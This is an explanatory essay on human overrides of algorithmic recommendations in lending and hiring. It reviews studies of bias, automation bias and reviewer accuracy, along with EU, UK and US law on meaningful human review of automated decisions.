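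Overrides can widen a gap even when a loan officer has no prejudice. Suppose 100 applicants from each of two neighbourhoods score just below the cut-off, and 30 in each group are good risks. The officer lives in one neighbourhood and knows half of the good applicants there, but only a tenth of those in the other. If she approves the good applicants she knows, 15 of her neighbours get loans and only three from the other neighbourhood do. All 18 loans are sound, but equally good applicants had very different chances of approval because of where the officer lives.

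### How override rates change a gap

If a model rejects a share *m* of a group, and people reverse a share *l* of those rejections (the low-side override rate) and a share *h* of the acceptances (the high-side rate), the group's final rejection rate is *m*(1 − *l*) + (1 − *m*)*h*. Suppose the model rejects 40% of one group and 20% of another, and people reverse 10% of rejections and 5% of acceptances in both groups. The final rejection rates are 39% and 22%, so the gap falls from 20 points to 17, even if reviewers choose whom to override at random.

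A lender can't tell whether people corrected a biased model or acted on prejudice just by checking whether overrides narrowed or widened the gap between groups. It has to compare override rates for applicants with similar risks.

### Mortgage lenders and automated recommendations

Most US mortgage lenders run applications through automated systems whose recommendations they can override. The main systems belong to Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the Federal Housing Administration, government-backed bodies that buy or insure mortgages. The systems cannot use an applicant's race or neighbourhood. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) compared the systems' recommendations with lenders' decisions on nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019.

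| Applicants | System denied | Lender denied | Lender and system disagreed | System's approvals reversed | System's denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 5% | 8% | 8% | 6% | 50% |
| Black | 14% | 18% | 15% | 11% | 39% |
| Hispanic | 7% | 11% | 10% | 8% | 43% |
| Asian | 5% | 10% | 8% | 7% | 30% |

The last two columns are calculated from the other three. Of every 100 white applicants, the systems denied five and lenders denied eight, a net increase of three. Lenders disagreed with the systems in eight cases, so they added 5.5 denials and removed 2.5. The original figures are whole percentages, so the last column is approximate.

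If lenders had reversed recommendations for Black applicants at the same rates as for white applicants, they would have denied about 12% of Black applicants instead of 18%. But Black applicants' credit scores were about 40 points lower on average, so more of those who passed the automated check may have passed narrowly. Many of the reversals were also not individual overrides. A lender may refuse a loan because it can't verify the applicant's income, or because it holds all applicants to a stricter rule than the system's.

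Bhutta and colleagues then compared applicants with the same automated recommendation and similar credit scores, debts, incomes, down payments and locations, allowing for differences between lenders. The gap with white applicants shrank to 2 percentage points for Black applicants and about 1 for Hispanic applicants. For Asian applicants it rose slightly, from 1.2 points to 1.4. Even then, lenders were more likely to deny minority applicants whom the system had approved and to approve white applicants whom it had denied.

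### What an unexplained gap means

The remaining gap could reflect prejudice, or risks that the lender saw and the researchers didn't. Suppose two applicants have the same credit score, income and debt, but one has six months of savings and the other has none. The lender knows about the savings, but the researchers' data leave them out. If Black applicants have less saved on average, the data will show a racial gap even if the lender ignores race.

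The automated systems help test whether hidden differences in risk explain the gaps in denials, because they use savings but not race. With similar controls, they were still 1.5 percentage points more likely to deny Black applicants than white ones, so the two groups must have differed in ways missing from the data. The gap with white applicants was about zero for Hispanic applicants and 0.2 points for Asian applicants, so hidden risk is a better explanation for the Black–white gap than for the other two.

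Bhutta and colleagues also ranked the 100 largest lenders by how strictly they treated white applicants. The unexplained Black–white gap was 3.8 points among the strictest third of lenders and 0.7 among the least strict. Borrowers at stricter lenders paid late less often than their recorded characteristics would predict. This suggests that these lenders applied tougher standards to everyone, which more minority applicants failed to meet. But underwriters at strict lenders have more occasions to refuse people, so bias could contribute to the larger gap.

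Statistical controls can also hide discrimination. If a loan officer doesn't help a Black applicant document her overtime pay, her recorded income will be too low and the refusal will seem justified. Bhutta and colleagues found no sign that lenders understated minority borrowers' incomes more often, though they could check only people who had received a mortgage. But they found that Black borrowers were much more likely to have had to redo paperwork because of delays. Lenders often cited incomplete applications or failed verification for otherwise unexplained denials, especially for Hispanic and Asian applicants. A bank that audits only the final decision would miss unequal help with the application.

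An earlier study of Boston lenders in the 1990s found an unexplained gap of about 8 points for Black and Hispanic applicants. Bhutta and colleagues attribute the fall since then mainly to better compliance with fair-lending law. NBER's *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending* summarises research which found that from 2009 to 2015 in-person lenders rejected minority applicants about 6% more often than comparable white applicants, while algorithmic lenders showed no difference. But Bhutta and colleagues point out that the published version of that research didn't control for credit scores. In their own data, the unexplained Black–white gap was 1.9 points larger at online lenders that automated more of the process.

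### Pandemic loans with no credit risk

Lenders had much less reason to worry about hidden risk under the Paycheck Protection Program, the US government's 2020 pandemic relief program for small businesses. A firm's payroll determined the size of its loan, and the government guaranteed the whole amount. Private lenders still decided whom to serve, and many had far more applications than they could process.

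Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024), in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, estimated business owners' race from their names and locations. Black-owned firms received 26.5% of the loans made by highly automated online lenders, but 3.3% of those made by small banks. When some small banks automated their loan processing, the share of their loans going to Black-owned firms rose by 6 percentage points compared with similar banks, from a starting share of 4.4%.

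Much of the difference between lenders came from factors other than how staff treated applicants. Automated lenders could afford to make smaller loans and didn't need a branch nearby, and both helped Black-owned firms. Black-owned firms were 40 percentage points more likely than other firms to have borrowed from an automated online lender, but the difference fell to 12 points after the researchers accounted for such factors. At the banks that automated, the same kind of adjustment reduced the gain from 6 points to 4.3.

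The best evidence of unequal treatment comes from about 280,000 applications that a lending marketplace sent to different lenders almost at random. Black-owned firms were 3.9 percentage points less likely than similar firms to get a loan if the marketplace sent their application to a conventional lender, but there was no gap at automated lenders. The effect of bank automation was also larger in places with more signs of racial hostility, such as racist internet searches.

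One of the researchers works for Ocrolus, which analyses financial documents for lenders and supplied some of the data. More importantly, the automated lenders were checking payroll documents rather than predicting default, so bank staff had no score to override. The study shows how staff discretion over whose file to process first can harm a group. A lender with a backlog should therefore track who waits for a review as well as who gets an override.

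### Gender balance on a recruitment platform

In hiring, people have sometimes chosen a more balanced group than the model did. Li and colleagues estimated that recruiters selected a larger share of Black and Hispanic applicants than an ordinary model would have. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* found a similar pattern for women at Jobindex, the Danish job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025.

For both recruiters and the algorithm, the study divides the share of women's CVs selected by the share of men's CVs selected. A ratio of 1 means women and men were selected at the same rate. If recruiters contact 10 of every 1,000 men in the database and 7 of every 1,000 women, the ratio is 0.7. The study takes the same number of top picks from the algorithm for each job as the recruiter contacted.

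| Who chose the candidates | Women's share selected ÷ men's |
|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the algorithm's list | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who used the list, over the whole process | 0.854 |
| The same recruiters, choosing from the list | 0.791 |
| The same recruiters, in their own search afterwards | 0.876 |

Some of the improvement over the algorithm came when recruiters rejected people on its list, the step most like an override. For jobs where recruiters used the list, the ratio was 0.710 among its top picks and 0.791 among the people they contacted from it. The latter was still below the 0.813 for recruiters who skipped the list, so any advantage from combining people and the algorithm arose in the later search.

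Recruiters may have noticed that the list favoured certain careers and looked elsewhere. They could not have added women by name, because Jobindex hides candidates' names, photos and gender. The reason could also be mechanical, because once recruiters have contacted suitable men from a male-heavy list, women make up a larger share of the suitable candidates who remain.

The jobs themselves may also have differed. Recruiters decided whether to use the list for each job, partly based on its industry and difficulty, and the ratio varied from 0.37 in telecommunications to 3.19 in hairdressing. The algorithm's own picks had a ratio of 0.710 for jobs where recruiters used the list and 0.699 for all jobs, which implies roughly 0.68 for the jobs where they skipped it. If the algorithm's picks were about 0.03 more balanced in one set of jobs, much of the recruiters' advantage of 0.041 could have the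 same cause. (The paper gives that advantage as 0.063, which doesn't match its own averages.)

The main ratio also compares women and men in the whole database, rather than only those qualified for the job. If most vacancies are for electricians and most qualified electricians are men, an unbiased recruiter will have a ratio below 1. Jobindex knows whom its recruiters contacted, but not whom employers hired. The results give a reason to let recruiters search beyond an algorithm's list, but they can't show that doing so got more women hired.

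### Sending only uncertain cases to people

A lender might try to limit discretion by sending human reviewers only cases where its model is uncertain. *Unequal Uncertainty* warns that this can burden groups with thin credit records, about whom the model has little data.

Suppose a model is uncertain about 10% of applicants with long credit records and 30% of those with thin ones. If the lender hides those predictions and asks an officer to decide from scratch, applicants with thin records are three times as likely to wait for a manual review and have their result depend on which officer reads the file. The officer also loses a prediction that might have helped, even though it was uncertain.

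The lender could instead show the prediction with a yellow flag. The officer would still see the prediction, but a hurried officer might treat the flag as a mark against the applicant. Under the UK's Equality Act 2010, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. *Unequal Uncertainty* argues that hiding predictions would be harder to defend than flagging them, partly because flagging is a less harmful alternative. Its lending example is hypothetical, so a lender would need to check how its own officers respond to the flags.

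The lender also has to choose how to measure uncertainty. The paper uses entropy, −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*), where *p* is the predicted chance of default. Entropy peaks at 1 when *p* is 50%. The lender in the earlier examples breaks even at 10%, where entropy is only 0.47, so if it used entropy to pick cases for review, it would send officers many applicants who are plainly too risky and few close calls.

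Entropy is also the same for any two applicants with a predicted 10% chance of default, even if the model was trained on hundreds of borrowers like one of them and only five like the other. A measure that captured this difference would send even more people with thin records to manual review. Giving the model more data about these applicants would help more. Fannie Mae, for example, has added rent payments to the data its system uses since the period Bhutta and colleagues studied.

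### Discretion as a source of discrimination

Under US law, a policy of leaving decisions to managers can itself be discriminatory. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank and Trust* (1988), Clara Watson, a Black bank teller in Texas, had applied for four promotions and lost each one to a white candidate. The bank had no formal criteria and relied on the judgement of white supervisors. The Supreme Court held that employees could use disparate impact to challenge subjective decisions like these, without proving that anyone intended to discriminate.

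The Court had already applied disparate impact to written tests and diploma requirements. It reasoned that if subjective decisions were exempt, an employer could protect a discriminatory test just by adding a brief interview and not making the test score final. By the same reasoning, an employer that lets managers override a hiring model's recommendations can't avoid responsibility for the model's effects by pointing to the managers' discretion.

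Large groups of workers have found such claims harder to bring since *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011). The Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue together over pay and promotions, largely because local managers had made the decisions separately. An employer that gives its managers more discretion may therefore be harder for workers to sue as a group, even if the discretion does more harm.

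Lenders have faced similar claims over prices. A car lender typically sets an interest rate based on the borrower's risk, and the dealer may add to it and keep some of the extra. In 2013 federal agencies alleged that this practice at Ally Financial had caused about 235,000 minority borrowers to pay more than similar white borrowers. Ally agreed to pay $98 million. In 2011 the mortgage lender Countrywide had agreed to pay $335 million over allegations that, among other things, it charged Black and Hispanic borrowers higher prices, which loan officers and brokers could partly set themselves.

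The agencies had no record of car buyers' race and estimated it from names and addresses, which critics said exaggerated the differences. A lender can limit the possible harm without resolving that dispute. Under a 2015 settlement, Honda's finance company capped the amount dealers could add to interest rates at 1.25 percentage points on loans of up to five years and 1 point on longer ones. The average additions for two groups of borrowers then can't differ by more than 1.25 points, however dealers use their discretion.

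### Discarding results because of race

An employer that finds a racial gap in its model's recommendations might want to discard them or tell managers to make more exceptions for the lower-scoring group. *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) limits its freedom to do so. New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters promotion exams, and the results would have left no Black candidate eligible for immediate promotion. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. Some white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter who had passed the exams then sued.

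The Supreme Court ruled five to four for the firefighters. It held that the city had treated them differently because of race, and that fear of a lawsuit was not enough to justify this. The city would have needed strong evidence that it would lose a disparate-impact case, for example because the exams weren't related to the job or because it had refused to use an equally good, less harmful alternative.

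The Court left employers free to consider fairness when they design a test, so an employer can examine a model for unequal effects before using it and choose job-related questions that don't needlessly exclude people. A manager can also make an exception for a Black applicant because she has seen him do the work well. But if she records that she hired him to improve the racial balance, that record will be evidence of disparate treatment.

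### Disparate-impact enforcement in late 2026

Federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact law in employment. In September 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) told its offices to close complaints based only on disparate impact, though the workers who filed them can still sue, according to The Independent's *Civil rights agency drops a key tool used to investigate workplace discrimination*.

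In October 2026 the EEOC sent the White House a final rule that would withdraw most of its 1978 guidance on checking hiring tests for unequal effects. The guidance includes the four-fifths rule, a rough standard that treats a selection rate below 80% of another group's as a warning sign. National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* reports that the agency planned for the rule to take effect in January 2027.

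The EEOC also voted that month to withdraw its guidance on criminal records. According to Duane Morris' *EEOC Rescinds Its Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance In 2-1 Vote* (2026), the guidance had encouraged employers to let applicants who failed a background check explain their circumstances. In effect, it had encouraged employers to consider low-side overrides.

These changes do not alter Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against job discrimination. If a worker shows that a practice has an unequal effect, the employer must still prove that the practice is job-related and necessary. The worker can then win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative, according to National Law Review's *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (2026).

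Credit law has changed more. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau amended Regulation B, effective July 21, 2026, to state that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact. The amended rule still applies to neutral-looking criteria that a lender deliberately uses as a stand-in for race or another protected trait, according to Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule*. Two lawsuits challenge the rule. Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB's Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward* reports that the court papers in the earlier one aren't due to be complete until January 12, 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed the other on October 29, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

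As of May 2026, mortgage borrowers could still bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, and some state laws cover other loans too. The rule's effects should therefore be largest in areas such as car loans, credit cards and personal loans, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). While the rule stands, federal agencies would find it hard to bring another case like Ally's without evidence of intent.

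Disparate treatment remains illegal in hiring and lending. If officers approve low-scoring white applicants and reject similar Black applicants, the lender's override records could help prove it. Federal agencies now put less pressure on a lender whose model scores a group too low, but a lender that tells officers to override more often for that group risks a disparate-treatment claim. It would be safer to find out what the model is missing, such as rent payments, and count it for every applicant.

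## Whether human reviewers catch the model's errors

Reviewers have to notice an error before they can correct it, so letting them override the model protects few applicants if they aren't paying attention. But even reviewers who study every file closely may reverse many correct recommendations.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In the early 2020s, Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters to find out whether better AI makes people less careful. They earned about $40 an hour on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each read 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview, judging only mathematical ability.

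Employers rarely learn how good their rejected applicants were. Dell'Acqua avoided this problem by building the applications from an OECD survey of adult skills, which had measured each person's maths ability. The right decision was to interview anyone whose measured ability was above a set threshold and reject anyone below it.

Some recruiters, chosen at random, worked without AI. The others got recommendations from an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or always, and Dell'Acqua told them how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were for practice, with feedback after each one, and only the last 32 counted. The results leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. In the table, the figures for accuracy and time with AI are the average without AI plus the AI's estimated effect.

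| AI's accuracy | Recommendations followed | Right decisions | Score out of 10 | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72% | 7.1 | 20 |
| 75% | 53% | 75% | 7.4 | 30 |
| 85% | 74% | 74% | 7.2 | 19 |
| Perfect | 85% | 85% | 7.8 | 19 |

Recruiters whose AI was 75% accurate did slightly better than those whose AI was 85% accurate. They made the right decision only 1 percentage point more often, which could easily be chance. The gap is clearer, though still only borderline significant, in a score that also counts confidence, from 1 for a wrong decision made with extreme confidence to 10 for a right one made with extreme confidence. An employer cares mostly about who gets an interview, so this is weak evidence for choosing a worse AI.

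The recruiters' results also look poor next to the AI's own. Those with the 85% AI could have been right 85% of the time by following it blindly, but they managed 74%. For every 100 applications they overrode it about 26 times, and the averages imply that only about eight of those overrides were right. They therefore missed about seven of its 15 mistakes and added 18 of their own. By the same calculation, recruiters with the 75% AI overrode it 47 times and were right about half the time, so they ended up about as accurate as the AI. (They would have to have caught nearly all of its 25 mistakes, which seems too good for people who were right 72% of the time without help, so these splits are rough.)

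The better AI didn't clearly make recruiters careless either. Recruiters who used it spent about as long on each application as those with no AI. The weaker AI made recruiters spend about ten seconds longer.

### Why a reviewer might stop checking

Dell'Acqua explains the result with a model in which a recruiter gains 1 from a right decision and can give up *C* to find out for certain whether a candidate is good. She checks only when the chance that the machine is wrong is greater than *C*.

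The machine gives each candidate a signal *s* between 0 and 1. If a share *p* of all candidates are good, the chance that this one is good is

*ps*^(*a*−1) / [*ps*^(*a*−1) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)^(*a*−1)],

where *a* is the machine's precision, which is 1 for a useless machine and rises as the machine improves. Take a signal of 0.7 when half of all candidates are good. With a precision of 2, the candidate has a 70% chance of being good. With a precision of 5, the chance is 97%. A recruiter whose cost of checking is 0.1 would check in the first case, where she has a 30% chance of being wrong, but not in the second, where she has a 3% chance.

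A reviewer makes no mistakes if the model is useless, because she checks every candidate, or if it is perfect, even though she checks none. If the model is somewhere in between, she makes mistakes on some of the candidates she doesn't check, so a better model can lead to worse decisions.

It makes sense for the recruiter in this model to accept a 3% risk of a mistake to save effort worth a tenth as much as a right decision. The problem is that a mistake harms the candidate rather than her.

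The model's weak point is its assumption that checking always reveals the truth. Under that assumption, a recruiter who underrates the AI can only make better decisions, because she checks more often. But real recruiters who distrust the AI also overrule good advice. Dell'Acqua told his recruiters that the perfect AI was right more than 99% of the time, but they still reversed about 15% of its recommendations, and every reversal was a mistake. The perfect AI raised the accuracy of experienced recruiters by 11 points and that of less experienced ones by 17. With the 75% AI, experienced recruiters gained about 3 points and the others gained almost nothing.

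### What an override rate can't show

An auditor who suspects that reviewers are just clicking "approve" will probably look at their override rate first. But reviewers with the same rate can do very different work. Suppose a model is wrong about 50 of 1,000 applicants:

| | Errors corrected | Right recommendations reversed | Override rate | Mistakes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer | 40 | 19 | 5.9% | 29 |
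| Careless reviewer | 5 | 54 | 5.9% | 99 |

If the model is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and a reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors and reverses a share *f* of its correct recommendations, the override rate is *ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*. Knowing this rate isn't enough to determine both *c* and *f*. In Angelova and colleagues' study, for example, the bail judges who outperformed the algorithm overrode it about as often as the other judges did.

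A high override rate can come from a bad model as easily as from a bad reviewer, and a very low one may mean that the reviewer isn't reading the files or that the model rarely needs correcting.

A low override rate can still show that review is failing if the lender knows how often the model is wrong. If reviewers reverse only two of the 1,000 recommendations above, they can't have corrected more than two of the 50 errors. But many of a credit model's errors result from events no one could have foreseen, such as a borrower falling ill a year later, so a lender should compare the override rate with the number of errors a careful reviewer could have found in the file.

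### Following a biased AI

Some errors are hard to see in any one file. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people, recruited online rather than from hiring departments, to screen résumés with a simulated AI. In each round they had four minutes to choose three of five applicants for a job. Four of the five were men with similarly good work histories, two white and two Black, Hispanic or Asian. The fifth was unqualified, and the AI never recommended him.

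Each participant did one round without AI and three with AI recommendations, which were balanced in one round, moderately racially biased in another and severely biased in the third. The researchers based the moderate bias on how real language models ranked similar résumés. Because participants had to choose three people, they usually ended up favouring one racial group. The table covers high-status jobs, such as construction manager and nurse practitioner.

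| AI's recommendations | How often the AI favoured white applicants | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | Equal treatment | 49% |
| Moderately favoured white applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Only white applicants | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately favoured other applicants | 26% | 25% |
| Only other applicants | 0% | 9% |

The AI influenced even participants who rated its recommendations as poor. When it recommended only non-white applicants for high-status jobs, these participants were about 45 points less likely to favour white applicants than they were without AI.

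The participants had little reason to resist the AI, though, because the four qualified applicants were about equally good and each participant saw a severely biased set of recommendations only once. The experiment doesn't show that people would follow an AI in choosing a clearly worse applicant. The researchers also excluded the 15% of rounds in which participants picked the unqualified man, which removed some of the least attentive decisions.

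Shortlists often contain several applicants of similar quality, and a small bias in the AI's recommendations can decide which of them gets an interview. An employer is much more likely to find this bias by counting recommendations across hundreds of applicants than by relying on each recruiter to notice it in a handful of résumés.

Wilson and colleagues also tested a possible remedy by having some participants take an implicit association test before screening applicants. The test is a sorting task that measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. These participants were about 13% more likely to choose applicants who went against the stereotype for the job, but none of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant.

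### Admissions officers and an arbitrary score

Experienced staff with more to read may be harder to sway. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, studied 19,545 applications to a selective US university in 2022. Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 based on each applicant's predicted chance of admission.

Showing officers false scores would have been unfair, so the researchers built two models of similar accuracy. One was trained on a single year of past applications and the other on two. The models scored 73% of applicants differently, by about two points on average. A computer randomly chose which model's score the officers saw. If officers had relied heavily on the score, applicants would have done better when officers saw the higher one.

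Among applicants whose two scores differed, the university admitted about 4.4% when officers saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. The estimated effect of 0.42 percentage points could be due to chance, and it did not grow steadily as the gap between the scores widened. But the margin of error includes effects of up to about 1.1 points, which would raise an applicant's chance of admission by about a quarter.

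Unlike the people in Wilson and colleagues' experiment, the officers had recommendation letters, which the models did not use. The university also presented the score as a rough guide to which applications needed attention, not as a recommendation. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most.

Lee and colleagues point out that the officers may have ignored the score or used it while discounting small differences. An officer who ignores a score doesn't pass on its errors, but doesn't benefit from it either. The study therefore shows that officers mostly resisted arbitrary variation, but not that they recognised when a score was wrong.

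Two earlier studies that Lee and colleagues cite come closer to testing whether reviewers catch a model's errors, and their results conflict. In a 2020 study by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues, staff on a child-welfare hotline were less likely to follow a risk score when the score on their screen was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. In a 2024 study by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova, people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate.

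### When people and AI beat either alone

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people, AI and the two together did the same task. On average, the combination performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone.

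When people performed better alone than the AI did, adding the AI improved their results by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI performed better alone, adding people worsened its results by 0.54 standard deviations.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe one study that used the same setup for different tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. When identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI.

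A loan officer may be like the bird experts when she has met the borrower, and like the hotel-review readers when the file contains only information the model has already used. An average across all her decisions would hide this difference, so the lender should measure her overrides separately for the two kinds of case.

### Oversight that makes a bad tool look safe

If reviewers often miss errors, a rule requiring human review may do harm. Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and argued that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. Requiring a person to sign off on decisions can make a flawed tool look acceptable, so an agency adopts it without fixing its problems. A lender could likewise avoid fixing its model by answering every complaint by saying that a loan officer makes the final decision.

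The evidence supports the first part of this argument better than the second. Experiments can show that reviewers miss errors, but they can't easily show that an organisation would have rejected a tool if nobody had promised to review its output. Some reviewers, such as the child-welfare staff, do seem to catch errors.

Green proposes that agencies first justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that the planned oversight works, then submit the justification and evidence for public approval. A private lender has no such public approval process, but it can still test its reviewers before relying on them.

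### Judging before seeing the recommendation

A reviewer who decides before seeing the model's recommendation can't copy it. Cowgill's résumé screeners agreed with the model much more often once they knew its recommendation, so their independent opinions could easily have been lost if they had seen it first.

A reviewer who judges an applicant before seeing the model's output may still be less accurate than the model. Dell'Acqua's recruiters were right 72% of the time without AI, so an employer that let their first judgement overrule an AI that was right 85% of the time would lose accuracy. The first judgement is more useful for choosing which files need a second look. If the reviewer and the model agree on 60 of 100 applicants, the reviewer can spend her remaining time on the other 40. Cowgill's comparison doesn't show whether this leads to better final decisions, and a full first reading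 of every file takes time.

### Showing reasons and giving feedback

Vaccaro and colleagues found that results did not differ significantly when people also saw the AI's explanation or confidence level. But Wang and colleagues found that loan evaluators got better at choosing when to disagree with the algorithm after seeing its reasons, so explanations may help only under some conditions.

Reviewers may be better at catching the model's errors when they find out whether their earlier decisions were right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' results. The typical study was one session of about 30 cases, without practice or feedback. Participants were told the correct answers as they went along in only ten of the 74 papers.

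When people saw explanations but got no feedback, people and the model together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 standard deviations better, although the margin of error includes zero. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. None of the studies randomly varied whether people got feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern.

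Loan officers get little feedback like this from their own work, but a lender could train them on old loans. It would show them the application and the model's reasons, ask for a decision, and then reveal whether the borrower repaid. Berger and colleagues warn that feedback helps much less when it is noisy, and a single loan's outcome is very noisy. Officers would need to see either results for groups of similar loans or individual cases with a clear factual error.

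### Planting errors

A lender can measure attention directly by adding test files with deliberate errors, such as an income with an extra zero. If an officer finds 30 of 40, she catches about 75% of such errors, give or take 13 points. The lender should also include test files in which the recommendation is right, or an officer could get a perfect score by reversing every recommendation. The files have to come from closed cases so that no real applicant gets a wrong decision.

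In Dell'Acqua's model, planted errors would also make reviewers more careful. If the effort of checking is set at 0.1, a recruiter won't check advice that is wrong 3% of the time. If one file in ten contains a planted error, the chance of an error rises to about 13%, and checking becomes worthwhile, provided she gets credit for finding the planted errors. The employer would get the extra attention that came with the 75% AI without giving real applicants worse recommendations, but it would have to pay for about 111 test files for every 1,000 real ones. Dell'Acqua did not test this, and reviewers might just learn to recognise the kinds of error their employer plants.

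### Giving each reviewer fewer cases

Officers at the Zhejiang lender did worse at peak hours, which suggests that a lighter workload would help. Dell'Acqua's results give less support for this. His recruiters spent less time per application in the second half of the scored task than in the first, especially those using the AI that was 75% accurate, but their accuracy hardly changed. They may have become faster with practice. They also worked for only about an hour, so the experiment can't show how reviewers perform after a full day of reading files.

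Extra time helps a reviewer only if there is more information to check. A loan officer can use ten more minutes to phone the applicant's employer or compare a payslip with the income on the form. A screener who has already read a one-page résumé has little left to check, so letting her contact the applicant would prevent more mistakes than giving her extra time.

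## What the law requires of human review

An employer or lender can't always choose whether to let people override its model. In the European Union, the UK and some US states, an applicant rejected by software can sometimes insist that a person look at the case. The laws differ on what that person must do and whether human review frees the company from other duties.

### Power to change the outcome

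The oldest of these rights is in Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision affects them significantly. The regulation's preamble cites as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human involvement.

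A company may still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, if the applicant explicitly consents or if another law authorises it. In the first two cases it must let the applicant explain their side, contest the decision and obtain "human intervention".

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so if a clerk signs each refusal, the company can argue that a person made the decision and the article doesn't apply. European data protection authorities tried to close this gap in guidelines from 2018, which require the person to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data.

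In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit-scoring agency. A lender had refused a woman credit, and she asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. SCHUFA gave her the score and a rough account of its method, but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time.

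This ruling makes a lender's override rate legally relevant. A lender that often overrides the score has a better argument that its officers actually make the decisions. But officers could override it often and badly, so the rate is as poor a guide for a court as it is for an auditor.

The ruling also gives applicants rights against the agency that calculated the score. Staff at SCHUFA can correct a false record, but they are unlikely to know anything about a borrower that isn't in the file. A loan officer at the bank is more likely to have that knowledge, like the one who watched the baker get through two bad winters.

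The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive makes the lender responsible for human review. Member states had to apply it from 20 November 2026, and it covers most consumer loans up to €100,000, but not mortgages. If a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the borrower can ask the lender for an explanation, give their own view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. Because the assessment only has to involve automated processing, not rely solely on it, a lender can't avoid the duty by having an officer sign the refusal.

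### The AI Act's postponed duties

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals with overrides most directly. As adopted in 2024, it requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can disregard, override or reverse an output and stay aware of automation bias. High-risk systems include those that filter job applications or assess a person's creditworthiness. Under Article 26, the company using such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

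Neither article applies yet to hiring or credit. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027, partly because technical standards were late.

Even then, the duties will cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after that date. (Public authorities have until August 2030 to bring their older systems into compliance.) A private lender that installs a scoring model in November 2027 could therefore use it for years without meeting Article 14 as long as it doesn't significantly change the design, which gives it a reason to put off improvements. It may be unclear whether retraining a model on newer data counts as a significant design change, so a lender that needs to retrain after a recession should get advice first.

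Until December 2027, applicants in the EU must rely mainly on the GDPR and, for consumer loans, the credit directive. Those laws let rejected applicants ask for a person to review the decision. From then on, Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act will require companies to prepare their reviewers before anyone complains, which could also help applicants who never ask for a review.

### What counts as meaningful involvement

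The UK replaced its version of Article 22 in February 2026. Under the new Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. A UK lender may now automate most refusals without relying on consent or a contract, although tighter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records. The lender must tell applicants about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

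Article 22A doesn't list what a reviewer has to do, though ministers can make regulations on this. California's privacy regulator has been more specific. Under its rules on automated decisions, which companies must follow from 1 January 2027, a reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

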